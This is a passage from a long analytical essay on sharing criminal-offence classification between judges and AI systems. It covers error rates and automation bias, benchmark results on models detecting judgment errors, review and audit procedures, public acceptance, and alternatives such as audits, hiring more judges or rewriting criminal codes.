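The benefit of separate answers depends on how disagreements are settled. If a second judge settles them and is right 85% of the time, overall accuracy reaches 95.2%. If she settles only the disagreements that remain when the AI answers first, which are 11% of cases, accuracy reaches 92.6%. Both figures are probably too high, because cases that divide a judge and an AI are likely to be harder than average. Settling disagreements between separate answers by coin toss would give only 87.5%, the same as when the AI answers first and there is no second judge, and it would save the first judge no time.

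Independent errors are also unlikely in practice. The judge and the AI may both trust a police summary that uses the word "wrenched", or both follow the same mistaken precedent. If they are both wrong in 6% of cases instead of 1.5%, while each is as accurate as before, they disagree in only 13% of cases. The court has fewer reviews to pay for and may take the greater agreement as a good sign, but four times as many errors go unnoticed. Even a perfect review of every disagreement could not raise accuracy above 94%.

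If the judge sees the AI's answer first under these conditions, and again adopts it in half the disagreements, her accuracy is still 87.5%, but the unnoticed errors rise to 8%. A court that tracked only accuracy would miss this increase. To reduce these errors, the judge should watch the footage and hear the witnesses herself instead of working from the summary the AI read or wrote.

### What the judge should check

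The judge should start with the facts the AI received. A statement may be missing or may be in a police officer's words. In the phone case, she would look for the woman's own account of her grip and any mention of the identical phone in the man's coat.

She should then check that the program used the version of the law in force on the day of the act, since a language model may have learned an old one. The check is quick, and it matters because an amended threshold, such as the value at which a theft becomes more serious, can change the offence.

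Checking the elements takes longer. For each one, the AI should cite the evidence it relied on, and the judge should check whether that passage supports the element or only uses a similar word. For example, the word "snatched" does not prove force. If the AI marks force as proven because of that word, the judge has found a gap in its reasoning, even if robbery turns out to be the right classification.

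Finally, she should look for defences the AI did not consider, including that no offence fits. The tests on Chinese prosecutors' decisions suggested that programs that learn from convictions are weak at this. She should ask what the man would have to prove or cast doubt on to be acquitted, and whether anything in the file helps him do it.

A judge cannot check much in four minutes, the time that court attorneys in Los Angeles have for a debt case. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide from a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, defines meaningful human oversight as review by someone who has access to information, enough time, training and the authority to override the system, and who must document the review and answer for it. A court that gives its judges an override button but no extra time would not meet this definition.

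### What the AI should check, and how well it can

An AI can check whether a judge's draft ruling omits an element of the crime, such as the force used in a robbery. It can look for inconsistent reasoning, as when the judge finds that a woman held a phone loosely and later relies on her tight grip. It can also report that the result differs from the results in similar cases. The judge can confirm an omission or an inconsistency by rereading her draft. A difference from other cases is harder to interpret, because the other courts may have been wrong or their cases may have been different.

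*AR-BENCH* tests how well language models find errors in judgments. It contains 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, each with one defendant. After a prosecutor explained the common kinds of error, three graduate students inserted errors into the charge, prison term or fine in some of them. In one case, a man had taken a deposit for land he had no right to sell, and the students changed his offence from contract fraud to ordinary fraud. In another, a drunk taxi driver had crashed and then become violent during a blood test. The students removed his conviction for obstructing officials and left only dangerous driving.

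Fourteen models had to say whether a judgment contained an error, name the type and correct it. Qwen3-Max, one of the best, was 92% accurate at telling whether there was an error, and GPT-5.1 was 86% accurate. Correcting the errors was harder. Qwen3-Max gave the right correction in 74% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 51%. The models were good at replacing a wrong charge but struggled to add a charge that the court had left out. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

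In a separate test, Qwen3-Max detected errors more accurately when it read the court's reasoning, even if that reasoning was flawed. Its accuracy was 91.8% with only the facts and the result, and 94.6% with the faulty reasoning added. Accuracy rose to 97.1% when the wrong result came with the original, correct reasoning, presumably because the model only had to detect that the two did not match. This suggests that AI is better at finding inconsistencies than at finding a mistake that the judge has argued for consistently. Adding the text of the cited laws slightly reduced accuracy.

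The study also compares people with Qwen3-Max on 150 judgments and claims that people did much better. People had higher macro-F1 scores for correcting errors (70.1 against 53.8) and for naming the type of error (100 against 92), but for detecting errors they scored 49.5 and the model 48.5. These detection scores look low but may be close to the maximum. If all 150 judgments contained an error, there were no sound judgments to recognise, so the macro-F1 could not exceed 50. In that case, both the people and the model found nearly every error.

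A sample like that cannot measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in a court where most judgments are right. On the full test, Qwen3-Max correctly classified about 90% of judgments as sound or flawed, averaged over the two groups. If it did equally well on both, and a court issued 1,000 judgments of which 50 named the wrong offence, the model would flag 45 of the 50 but also 95 of the 950 sound ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false. Real errors may also be harder to find than those in the test, because the students often pasted in reasoning from another case, which could fit the facts badly.

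### When a warning becomes pressure

A judge who receives two false warnings for every true one may learn to ignore them. She may also learn to avoid them by writing what the program predicts, especially if warnings can hurt her career.

A warning is helpful if only the judge sees it during the case, if it points to something she can check, and if she can reject it without penalty. It becomes pressure on her independence when her superiors see it before she has decided, when they count her warnings in assessing her work, or when disagreeing takes her much more effort than agreeing.

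Appeal courts also push judges toward uniform results, but they do so in public, after hearing both sides, and they give reasons. A private message that 84% of courts chose robbery gives the defence no argument to answer. Caterini cites a similar concern from the French writer S. Gaboriau, that the sheer number of precedents can threaten a judge's independence and impartiality. The party with fewer precedents on its side starts the case at a disadvantage.

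Warnings can also create the consensus they are meant to reflect. Suppose that, of every 100 cases in which someone tugs a phone away from its owner, courts classify 70 as robbery and 30 as theft. The program warns the 30 judges who chose theft, and half of them switch to robbery. The next year's data show 85 robberies and 15 thefts, so the warnings look better founded, although nobody has offered a new argument about what "force" means.

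Courts have legitimate reasons to monitor their judges. If a judge reduces robbery to theft whenever a particular lawyer appears, someone ought to find out. But this pattern is visible only across many cases, and the court can look for it after those cases have ended, so it does not need to alert the judge's superiors while she is still deciding whether a defendant used force.

### The defence, the prosecution, appeal courts and auditors

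The defence has the strongest reason to look for errors that the judge and the AI share, so it needs to see the AI's input and output. It should also be able to rerun the program with one word changed. The Council on Criminal Justice asks agencies to screen out any system that impairs a person's right to contest a decision, unless they can fix the problem. A program that suggests "robbery" to the judge, but that the defence can't examine or rerun, would arguably fail that test.

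The prosecution should set out the evidence for each element and disclose any program it used to choose the charge. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, writes that prosecutors already rely on AI software to support charging decisions. If the court uses the same program, the program's agreement with the charge is barely further evidence that the charge is correct. Using two different programs is better, though they may have been trained on the same judgments and so make the same mistakes.

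An appeal court should review the judge's reasons and evidence before it sees the AI's answer, and should not treat agreement between the judge and the AI as further proof. The court needs the AI's records when a party claims that the AI misstated a fact or improperly influenced the judge. When the court reclassifies an offence, it should send the correction to whoever maintains the AI, because otherwise the original judgment may remain in the data as a correct answer.

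Courts also need outside auditors. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that courts and prosecutors' offices lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools rigorously, while the companies that make them market directly to practitioners. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends testing by experts who work for neither the seller nor the agency, followed by a formal reassessment at least once a year. The council's funders include Microsoft, which sells AI, but these recommendations hardly favour sellers.

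The framework has five phases, from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use. Under the framework, an agency should pause if it cannot say what problem the AI would solve or why AI would solve it better than the alternatives. Many courts would probably have to pause at this point, because they do not know how often their judges choose the wrong offence. The framework does not deal specifically with choosing an offence, and neither do the three examples in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), which concern police reports, public defenders and prisons.

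Auditors should sample the cases in which the judge and the AI agreed on the classification, since nobody else has a reason to recheck them. In the invented example where the two answer separately and make independent errors, a random sample of 400 such cases would contain about 8 errors. If both were wrong in 6% of all cases, it would contain about 28. Auditors could therefore detect the shared errors from a fairly small sample, provided that the lawyers who classify the sampled cases see neither answer and the audit allows for cases in which more than one offence is defensible.

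### The phone case from start to finish

Suppose the prosecutor charges the man with robbery with injury, in a court where one professional judge decides and writes reasons. The court uses double classification and applies Caterini's rule to doubts about the law.

Before the hearing, both sides see the list of documents that the AI will read. The defence objects to a police summary in which the defendant "wrenched" the phone away, and the court replaces it with the woman's recorded statement. The defence also adds a photograph of the identical phone from his coat. The AI then lists the open questions without naming an offence: what he believed, how she was holding the phone and what made her fall. At the hearing, the woman says that she tightened her grip when she felt his hand and that his pull brought her down.

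The judge records her provisional answer, robbery with injury, and her finding on each element before she sees the AI's answer, which is theft. The AI's answer relies on the woman's statement to the police that she was holding the phone "loosely", and on the case of the snatched cigarette. The judge notices that the AI never received the transcript of the hearing. She has the court add it and run the program again, and both sides see both answers.

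The AI now accepts that the woman resisted. It says that most precedents would make this robbery, but still proposes theft because it considers the cigarette case a plausible basis for the milder reading. It also points out that the judge's draft doesn't mention the identical phone. The judge watches the footage again and sees the man put his own phone in his coat a minute before he took the woman's. She adds this to her reasons for rejecting his story, and explains that the cigarette case does not help him because nobody in that case had to overcome resistance.

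Because the disagreement remains, a second judge reads the evidence and both sets of reasons, without knowing which set the AI wrote. He agrees that the man used force, and both sides may comment on his opinion. The first judge then convicts the man of robbery with injury and signs the judgment.

| Stage | Who acts | Record kept |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file | Prosecution and defence | Documents supplied, objections and changes |
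| Listing open questions | AI | The list, with the versions of the program and the law |
| Provisional answer | Judge | Finding on each element, with the time |
| Separate answer | AI | Both runs, with the evidence and cases cited |
| Checking the draft | AI and judge | The warning and the judge's changes |
| Review | Second judge | Written opinion and the parties' comments |
| Judgment | First judge | Final reasons |
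| Appeal and audit | Appeal court and outside auditors | Corrections and the results of the sample |

The times show whether the judge had reached her own view before she saw the AI's. Keeping both runs prevents anyone from rerunning the program until it gives the answer they want and deleting the other results. The court should keep these records until the last possible appeal has ended.

No court has the resources to apply all these checks to every petty theft. In a minor case where the defendant has a lawyer and admits every element of the crime, the judge could record her classification before seeing the AI's and call in a second judge only if the two differed. The case should still go into the pool that auditors sample from, because a guilty plea can hide a wrong classification as easily as agreement between the judge and the AI can.

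## Is a shared decision the only feasible option now?

Many lawyers who welcome AI in criminal courts want it to help the judge and do no more. Zheng Yushuang (2024), in *The Embedding of Artificial Intelligence in the Rule of Law*, calls cooperation between people and machines the best prospect for "smart justice". Li Rongjia (2023), in *On artificial intelligence-assisted criminal justice decision-making*, holds that AI may assist a criminal decision but must not replace it. It is a stronger claim that sharing the decision is the only feasible arrangement at present. An argument for it needs five premises:

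1. Courts have too many cases, or decide them too unevenly, to manage without help.
2. AI is good enough to help classify crimes but not to classify them alone.
3. Law and institutions do not let a judge hand the decision over.
4. The public and judges accept help from AI but not replacement by it.
5. No other arrangement meets these constraints.

An arrangement is feasible if a court could adopt it with the technology, money, law and public support it has, and justified if the court ought to adopt it. For example, having judges sign every AI draft unread would be feasible but not justified.

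### Can courts cope without help?

Growing caseloads are putting courts under pressure. In late 2025, more than 79,600 criminal cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases in England and Wales. According to HackerNoon, the Ministry of Justice has said that the number could reach 100,000 by 2028, which would be an increase of roughly 7,000 to 10,000 cases a year. In China, caseloads were growing at double-digit rates when *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (Ji, 2021) described courtrooms turning into factories. Svantesson (2023), writing about cybercrime, finds it natural that courts short of resources are tempted by AI, but urges extreme caution.

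Classifying crimes probably accounts for a small share of the delay in the Crown Court, though there seem to be no figures. A contested case waits until a courtroom, a judge, barristers, witnesses and a jury are all available. Once the trial starts, the jury settles the offence, and the judge may only have to rule on whether the evidence can support the charge. If a robbery trial took ten hours, including half an hour for that ruling, a program that halved the time for the ruling would shorten the trial by 2.5%.

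Classification may cause more delay indirectly. A man who would admit theft has a reason to insist on a trial if the prosecutor charges him with robbery. A program that helped the prosecutor choose the right charge at the start might save all ten hours, but the judge would not be sharing a decision with it. Civil-law judges could save more time, because they write out their reasons, which a program can draft. The gains in Shanghai and Pakistan came from tools that did many jobs at once, so we can't tell from them how much time help with classification alone would save.

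An overloaded court also has a reason to avoid the safest way of sharing the decision, which is for the judge and the AI to classify the crime separately. This adds work, so a busy court will prefer to show the judge the AI's answer first, although more of their shared mistakes will then go unnoticed. Ji expects heavy caseloads, statutory deadlines and inertia to make judges depend on the program's draft sooner or later, even if it is officially only for reference.

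Inconsistency is a better reason to want help, although the evidence again comes from sentencing. In 2006, courts in China's Shandong province began using software to calculate sentences. The president of the Zichuan District Court, one of these courts, said that judges in rural, mountainous areas were often poorly qualified and abused their discretion, and that the software held them to a common standard. Wang Yijue (2025) writes that the strain caseloads put on resources has itself increased the risk that Chinese courts will sentence similar cases differently.

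But a program can't remove an inconsistency between the highest court's own rulings. Rodikova (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Judicial Discretion*, gives a civil example from Russia. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a company suing for defamation did not have to prove an established reputation, at least if it claimed no reputational loss. A year later the same court held that a claimant did have to prove this. Rodikova asks which ruling an AI would treat as correct. If the rulings had been about "force", a program trained on both would have had the same problem. It could point out the conflict, but someone would still have to resolve it.

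### Is AI good enough to help, but not to decide?

Much of the writing that would limit AI to assisting judges describes systems that courts would no longer buy. Ji worried that rule-based software could fall into useless loops if its makers simply formalised the statute and added a few explanatory rules. *Qualification of Crimes as a Computerised Process* (Shapoval, 2024) reviews programs that Soviet and Russian lawyers designed to classify crimes. In 1967 Kudryavtsev proposed joining the elements of every offence into one large diagram, which a person would work through by answering a program's yes-or-no questions. Later authors built a program for a single offence, killing someone by using more force than an arrest required. Another program, "Qualification", went to the Justice Ministry's department for military courts and helped to teach law students in Moscow.

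Shapoval considers these programs closer to manuals than to artificial intelligence. They could not process the evidence, so the user had to do the difficult part before answering. A current language model can read the case file, which largely removes that drawback. Other drawbacks she lists remain, including vague terms, overlapping offences, contradictions in the statute, and uncertainty over whether the program's maker or its user is responsible for a mistake.

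Rodikova's forecast shows how quickly views on feasibility can become outdated. In 2023 she concluded that AI was not feasible in Russian courts in the short or medium term, even for technical tasks such as digitising handwritten documents. She doubted that it could examine handwriting because it had not yet passed a CAPTCHA test. Two years later, more than a third of Russian courts reportedly used AI, mostly for clerical work. Some of her other reasons are less dated. She feared that outsiders would gain access to personal data, and she asked who would choose the "impeccable" judgments a program should learn from.

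Earlier models could not classify crimes alone, but that does not show whether today's best models can. The published tests mostly used facts that a court had already settled, and stronger models have come out since. Nobody appears to have given the best current models the raw files of contested criminal cases and compared their answers with those of judges. Until someone does, courts have good reason not to let a program convict people, though that reason would disappear if a program did well in a fair test.

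The claim that AI is good enough to assist judges is also uncertain, because no published experiment has tested whether judges classify crimes more accurately with its help. People who make this claim rely on evidence from other tasks, such as checking debt claims, and assume that a judge will catch the AI's mistakes.

### Do law and institutions rule out delegation?

Most of the rules discussed above reserve the final decision for a human judge, and Rodikova cites a 1992 Russian statute under which judges exercise judicial power as natural persons. But a legislature can amend such rules, and a rule against delegation does not require a court to share the decision with AI. Gujarat's courts comply with such a rule by keeping AI out of the decision altogether.

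Ji's institutional objection applies to sharing decisions as well as delegating them. He argues that if software drafts a judgment and a judge corrects it, the judge and the company that processes the data are in effect deciding together. This blurs the boundary between their powers and lets the judge blame the machine for a bad result. Rodikova adds that the developers do not have to meet judges' standards of qualification and reputation. Ji accepts that software can make responsibility harder to dodge by recording every step. But he doubts that a court system can hold a judge to account for a result that an algorithm largely determined, and he wants legislation on the courts to define the roles of judges, their assistants and the engineers. Without such a definition, a shared decision may formally satisfy the law while nobody is responsible in practice for classifying the crime as robbery.

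Appeals pose a further problem because, as Rodikova points out, an appeal court that uses the same program as the trial court will simply confirm the result. She would therefore keep AI out of cases from the first appeal onward. This safeguard would also be fairly easy to add to shared decisions, since far fewer cases reach an appeal court than a trial court.

### What do the public and judges accept?

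In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that members of the public rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or a decision they could interpret, and the researchers think such measures might close it. Much of the preference for a human seemed to come from a belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough. If so, the preference could fade as programs improve, or as people come to think they have.

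In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) asked whether it matters which part of a judge's work an algorithm does. Their exploratory survey divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Respondents generally thought algorithms were fairer in gathering information than in the other stages. Legal professionals were more critical than other respondents of automation in carrying out decisions.

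Neither study was about choosing between offences, but the second suggests that the public accepts only some kinds of help. In the phone case, people would probably be comfortable with a program that found every mention of the woman's grip. They might be less comfortable with one that read those passages and proposed "robbery", even though the judge would be responsible in both cases. In most of the shared arrangements described so far, the program proposes an offence.

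The evidence on judges is thinner. *Technologies Versus Justice* describes AI entering the courts without resistance from judges, who are eager to try it, but this is an observation, not a survey result. HackerNoon reports that 73% of respondents in UNESCO's survey of people who work in justice systems said mandatory rules were necessary, but people who want rules may want either more AI or less. Judges in Pakistan used their chatbot far more after training designed for their work, so their acceptance may depend partly on what they have learned to do with it.

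Senior officials in Russia distinguish between technology that helps officials and technology that replaces them. Loshkarev and Mingalimova quote Alexander Gutsan, the Prosecutor General, who told the upper house of parliament in 2025 that technology must not replace an official's human decision or personal responsibility for it. Such statements show what an institution will allow for now, but they are poor evidence of what defendants would accept, which might depend on how long they have waited for a trial.

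### Four other options

The claim that no other arrangement would work is the weakest part of the argument. The simplest alternative is to keep AI out of classification, as most courts presumably still do. Courts could still use AI for other work. The lawyer Ivan Soloviev, in the Russian news report *Portrait of a Killer* (NSN), suggests using it to sort claims, schedule hearings, store evidence and keep the record. If classification causes little of the delay, these uses could provide much of the relief that courts need. But wrong classifications would remain as common as they are now, and no court seems to know how common that is.

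Another option is to fully automate decisions on minor offences. Soloviev would let AI impose traffic fines when a camera has recorded the violation, but calls it "absolutely inapplicable" where the parties contest the case. Speeding is a crime in England, and a camera does most of the classifying when it compares a car's speed with the limit. Full automation is feasible here, and having a judge confirm each result would add little unless the driver disputed it. Buzova (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial System*, similarly wants courts to test AI on simple types of case before introducing it widely.

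It is difficult to decide how far automation should go. *The Practice Retrospect, Theoretical Destiny and Operation Image of Conviction Assisted by AI*, a Chinese article, describes cases with guilty pleas as the best present opportunity for AI to assist in convicting. These cases are easier than contested ones, but a guilty plea is less reliable than a speed camera reading because the defendant may not know that he has a defence. An offence is therefore suitable for automation if its elements are simple to measure, not just because the punishment is light or the defendant pleads guilty.

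A court could also use AI only to audit judgments after they are made. The judge would decide without seeing the program's answer, so she could not defer to it. In the earlier example based on *AR-BENCH*, where one judgment in 20 was wrong, lawyers would have to read 140 flagged files to find 45 errors. That is about three files per error, compared with about 20 if they picked files at random. The estimate of three assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the ones in that test.

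An audit does not reduce delay, and a man whose theft was wrongly classified as robbery may have served months in prison before anyone reads his file. He needs a procedure for reopening the case. But the court would learn from an audit how often its judges and the program are wrong, which it needs to know before it can decide whether they should share decisions.

Hiring more judges is the most direct way to address a shortage of judges. It requires money for salaries and years of training, and it does little to make decisions more consistent, since more judges may interpret "force" in more ways. Governments can combine hiring with other measures. According to Ji, Chinese courts have also diverted simple cases, checked how many cases a judge can handle in a year and changed the ratio of judges to support staff. Satterthwaite, quoted by HackerNoon, wants governments to ask "whether other solutions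 would be less risky" before they adopt AI. If the delays come from a shortage of courtrooms or barristers, neither more judges nor AI will shorten them by much.

| Arrangement | Effect on delay | Effect on wrong classifications | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in classification | None, but AI can still do clerical work | None | Courts miss errors that a program might catch |
| Automating minor offences | Less delay in those cases | Depends on how simple the elements are | Some defendants never see a judge |
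| Audit after judgment | Slightly more work | Finds errors late | Reviewing and reopening cases |
| More judges | Less delay, after some years | More time for each case, but perhaps more variation | Salaries and training |
| Shared decision | Less delay if the AI answers first, more work if both answer separately | Not yet tested | Errors that the judge and the AI share |

Every row describes something that at least some courts could do now, so a shared decision is not the only feasible option. Its defenders can still argue, correctly but more narrowly, that a court has to share the decision if it wants AI to influence the choice of offence before judgment and the law requires a human judge to remain responsible. But this is true only because it is close to the definition of a shared decision, and it gives a court no reason to want AI's influence at that point.

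### Rewriting the criminal code for machines

A legislature could also rewrite the criminal law to define each offence precisely enough for a program to apply it. Classification would then involve little judgement, and sharing the decision would matter less. Supporters of "Rules as Code" want governments to publish some laws in a form that computers can process. The Italian criminal lawyer Michele Papa, in *A que será que se destina?*, describes two ways of doing this. Engineers can translate an existing statute into code, as they already do for tax returns and road traffic. Or the legislature can write a machine-readable version from the start, an approach Australia and New Zealand have experimented with.

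Some elements of crimes need hardly any translation for an AI to apply them. One is the £200 limit for low-value shoplifting, provided that someone knows what the goods were worth. But Papa lists terms found throughout criminal codes that are hard to translate because they depend on experience and evaluation, such as "violence", "threat", "unjust profit" and "sexual act". He thinks intent and negligence would be harder still.

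In the phone case, for example, Parliament could define force as taking anything from a person's hand, which would make the cigarette snatch a robbery again, with a maximum sentence of life. It could require the thief to touch the victim's body, but then wrenching a basket from a woman's grasp would be only theft, even if she fell. It could set a minimum strength of pull, but nobody would have measured the pull when it happened. Each version is clearer than "force" but gives a result that many people would find absurd. The ban on analogy would also stop a court from filling any gaps, so if the code mentioned only things held in the hand, pulling a chain from someone's neck would not be robbery.

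Papa identifies other problems. Code has to be more precise than the statute, so whoever translates the statute into code has to make legal choices, and engineers have no democratic mandate and often little legal training. If a legislature publishes one version for people and another for machines, one has to prevail when they differ. Papa fears that the machine version would prevail and that citizens would receive only a courtesy translation. This matters particularly in criminal law, because people rely on the definition of an offence to know what they may not do, just as judges rely on it to know when they may convict. Maintaining the code would also be expensive. Ji warns that if someone neglects to update one definition when the law changes, the error can spread through every rule connected to it.

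Papa would therefore begin, if at all, with technical fields whose concepts are already formal. He also suggests another use of AI in writing criminal law. In cognitive science, a "script" is the typical sequence of events in a familiar situation, such as being seated, ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. A code might describe some crimes as scripts, and AI could look for recurring sequences in judgments and police files. A script for robbery might list the approach, the grab, the owner's resistance, the stronger pull and the escape. From this, a judge could see that resistance is the decisive step, but the script would not settle a case in which the owner let go at once. Papa stresses that nobody is now proposing that judges convict by comparing the facts with a script. People would still have to choose which sequences deserve punishment, "at least for the near future".

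Rewriting the criminal code is feasible for elements that consist of a number, a date or a licence. For elements such as "force" or "dishonesty", it would replace a judge's choice in each case with one crude choice by Parliament. Some reformers may want this, but it would take years and would not help a court with a backlog today.

### A transition or a permanent arrangement?

Some authors see shared decision-making as a transitional stage. According to Rodikova, the Russian scholar V. A. Laptev expects AI to work first as a judge's assistant, then to evaluate evidence, and in the long term possibly to replace judges in specific functions. Loshkarev and Mingalimova report that he would hold the operators liable at first, and in the medium term make AI systems legal persons liable for their own actions. A wrongly convicted person would seem to gain nothing from an AI system's liability unless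 someone had provided the system with money for compensation.

Others want the human role to be permanent. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) accepts AI that may make courts more efficient, but only if humans alone make the final decisions. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) grants that AI can present facts, summarise evidence and state the law much as a judge does, but distinguishes producing such text from judging. Loshkarev and Mingalimova also object on principle to replacing human judges. Ma Changshan's *The Reshaping Effects and Limits of Judicial AI* takes a more case-dependent view, arguing that in hard cases AI can promote formal justice but can hardly achieve substantive justice.

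Ji seems to belong to both groups. He advises caution "at this stage", which implies that a later stage might be different, but he also says we should always bear in mind the basic principle that AI is only an auxiliary means to justice. He is cautious because databases are incomplete and AI's legal reasoning is weak, faults that engineers may correct. His reason for the principle is that a court has to convince people through open argument between the parties, and he fears that relying on software would make that argument pointless. A more accurate program would not answer this objection and might strengthen it, because the parties would have even less reason to think that arguing could change the result.

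Better models would weaken the feasibility argument's premise that AI cannot classify crimes alone. They would probably also reduce the public's resistance, if it comes from doubts about accuracy, and legislatures could then remove the legal bars. Better models would not affect the view that a person must answer for a conviction, but that view concerns whether full automation is justified, not whether it is feasible. People who hold it should want a human judge even after full automation becomes feasible, while people who want a judge only to catch errors should accept full automation once the judge causes more errors than she catches.

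Those who expect a transition also need a way to tell when it is due. Rising agreement between judges and the AI would be the wrong signal, because judges may have stopped checking the AI's answers, and the program would then look accurate when measured against their judgments. To learn whether a program could safely classify thefts alone, a court would have to keep some judges deciding such cases without seeing its answers, and have independent lawyers compare their decisions with the program's. If a court drops that comparison to save time, it may reach full automation without anyone having decided on it.
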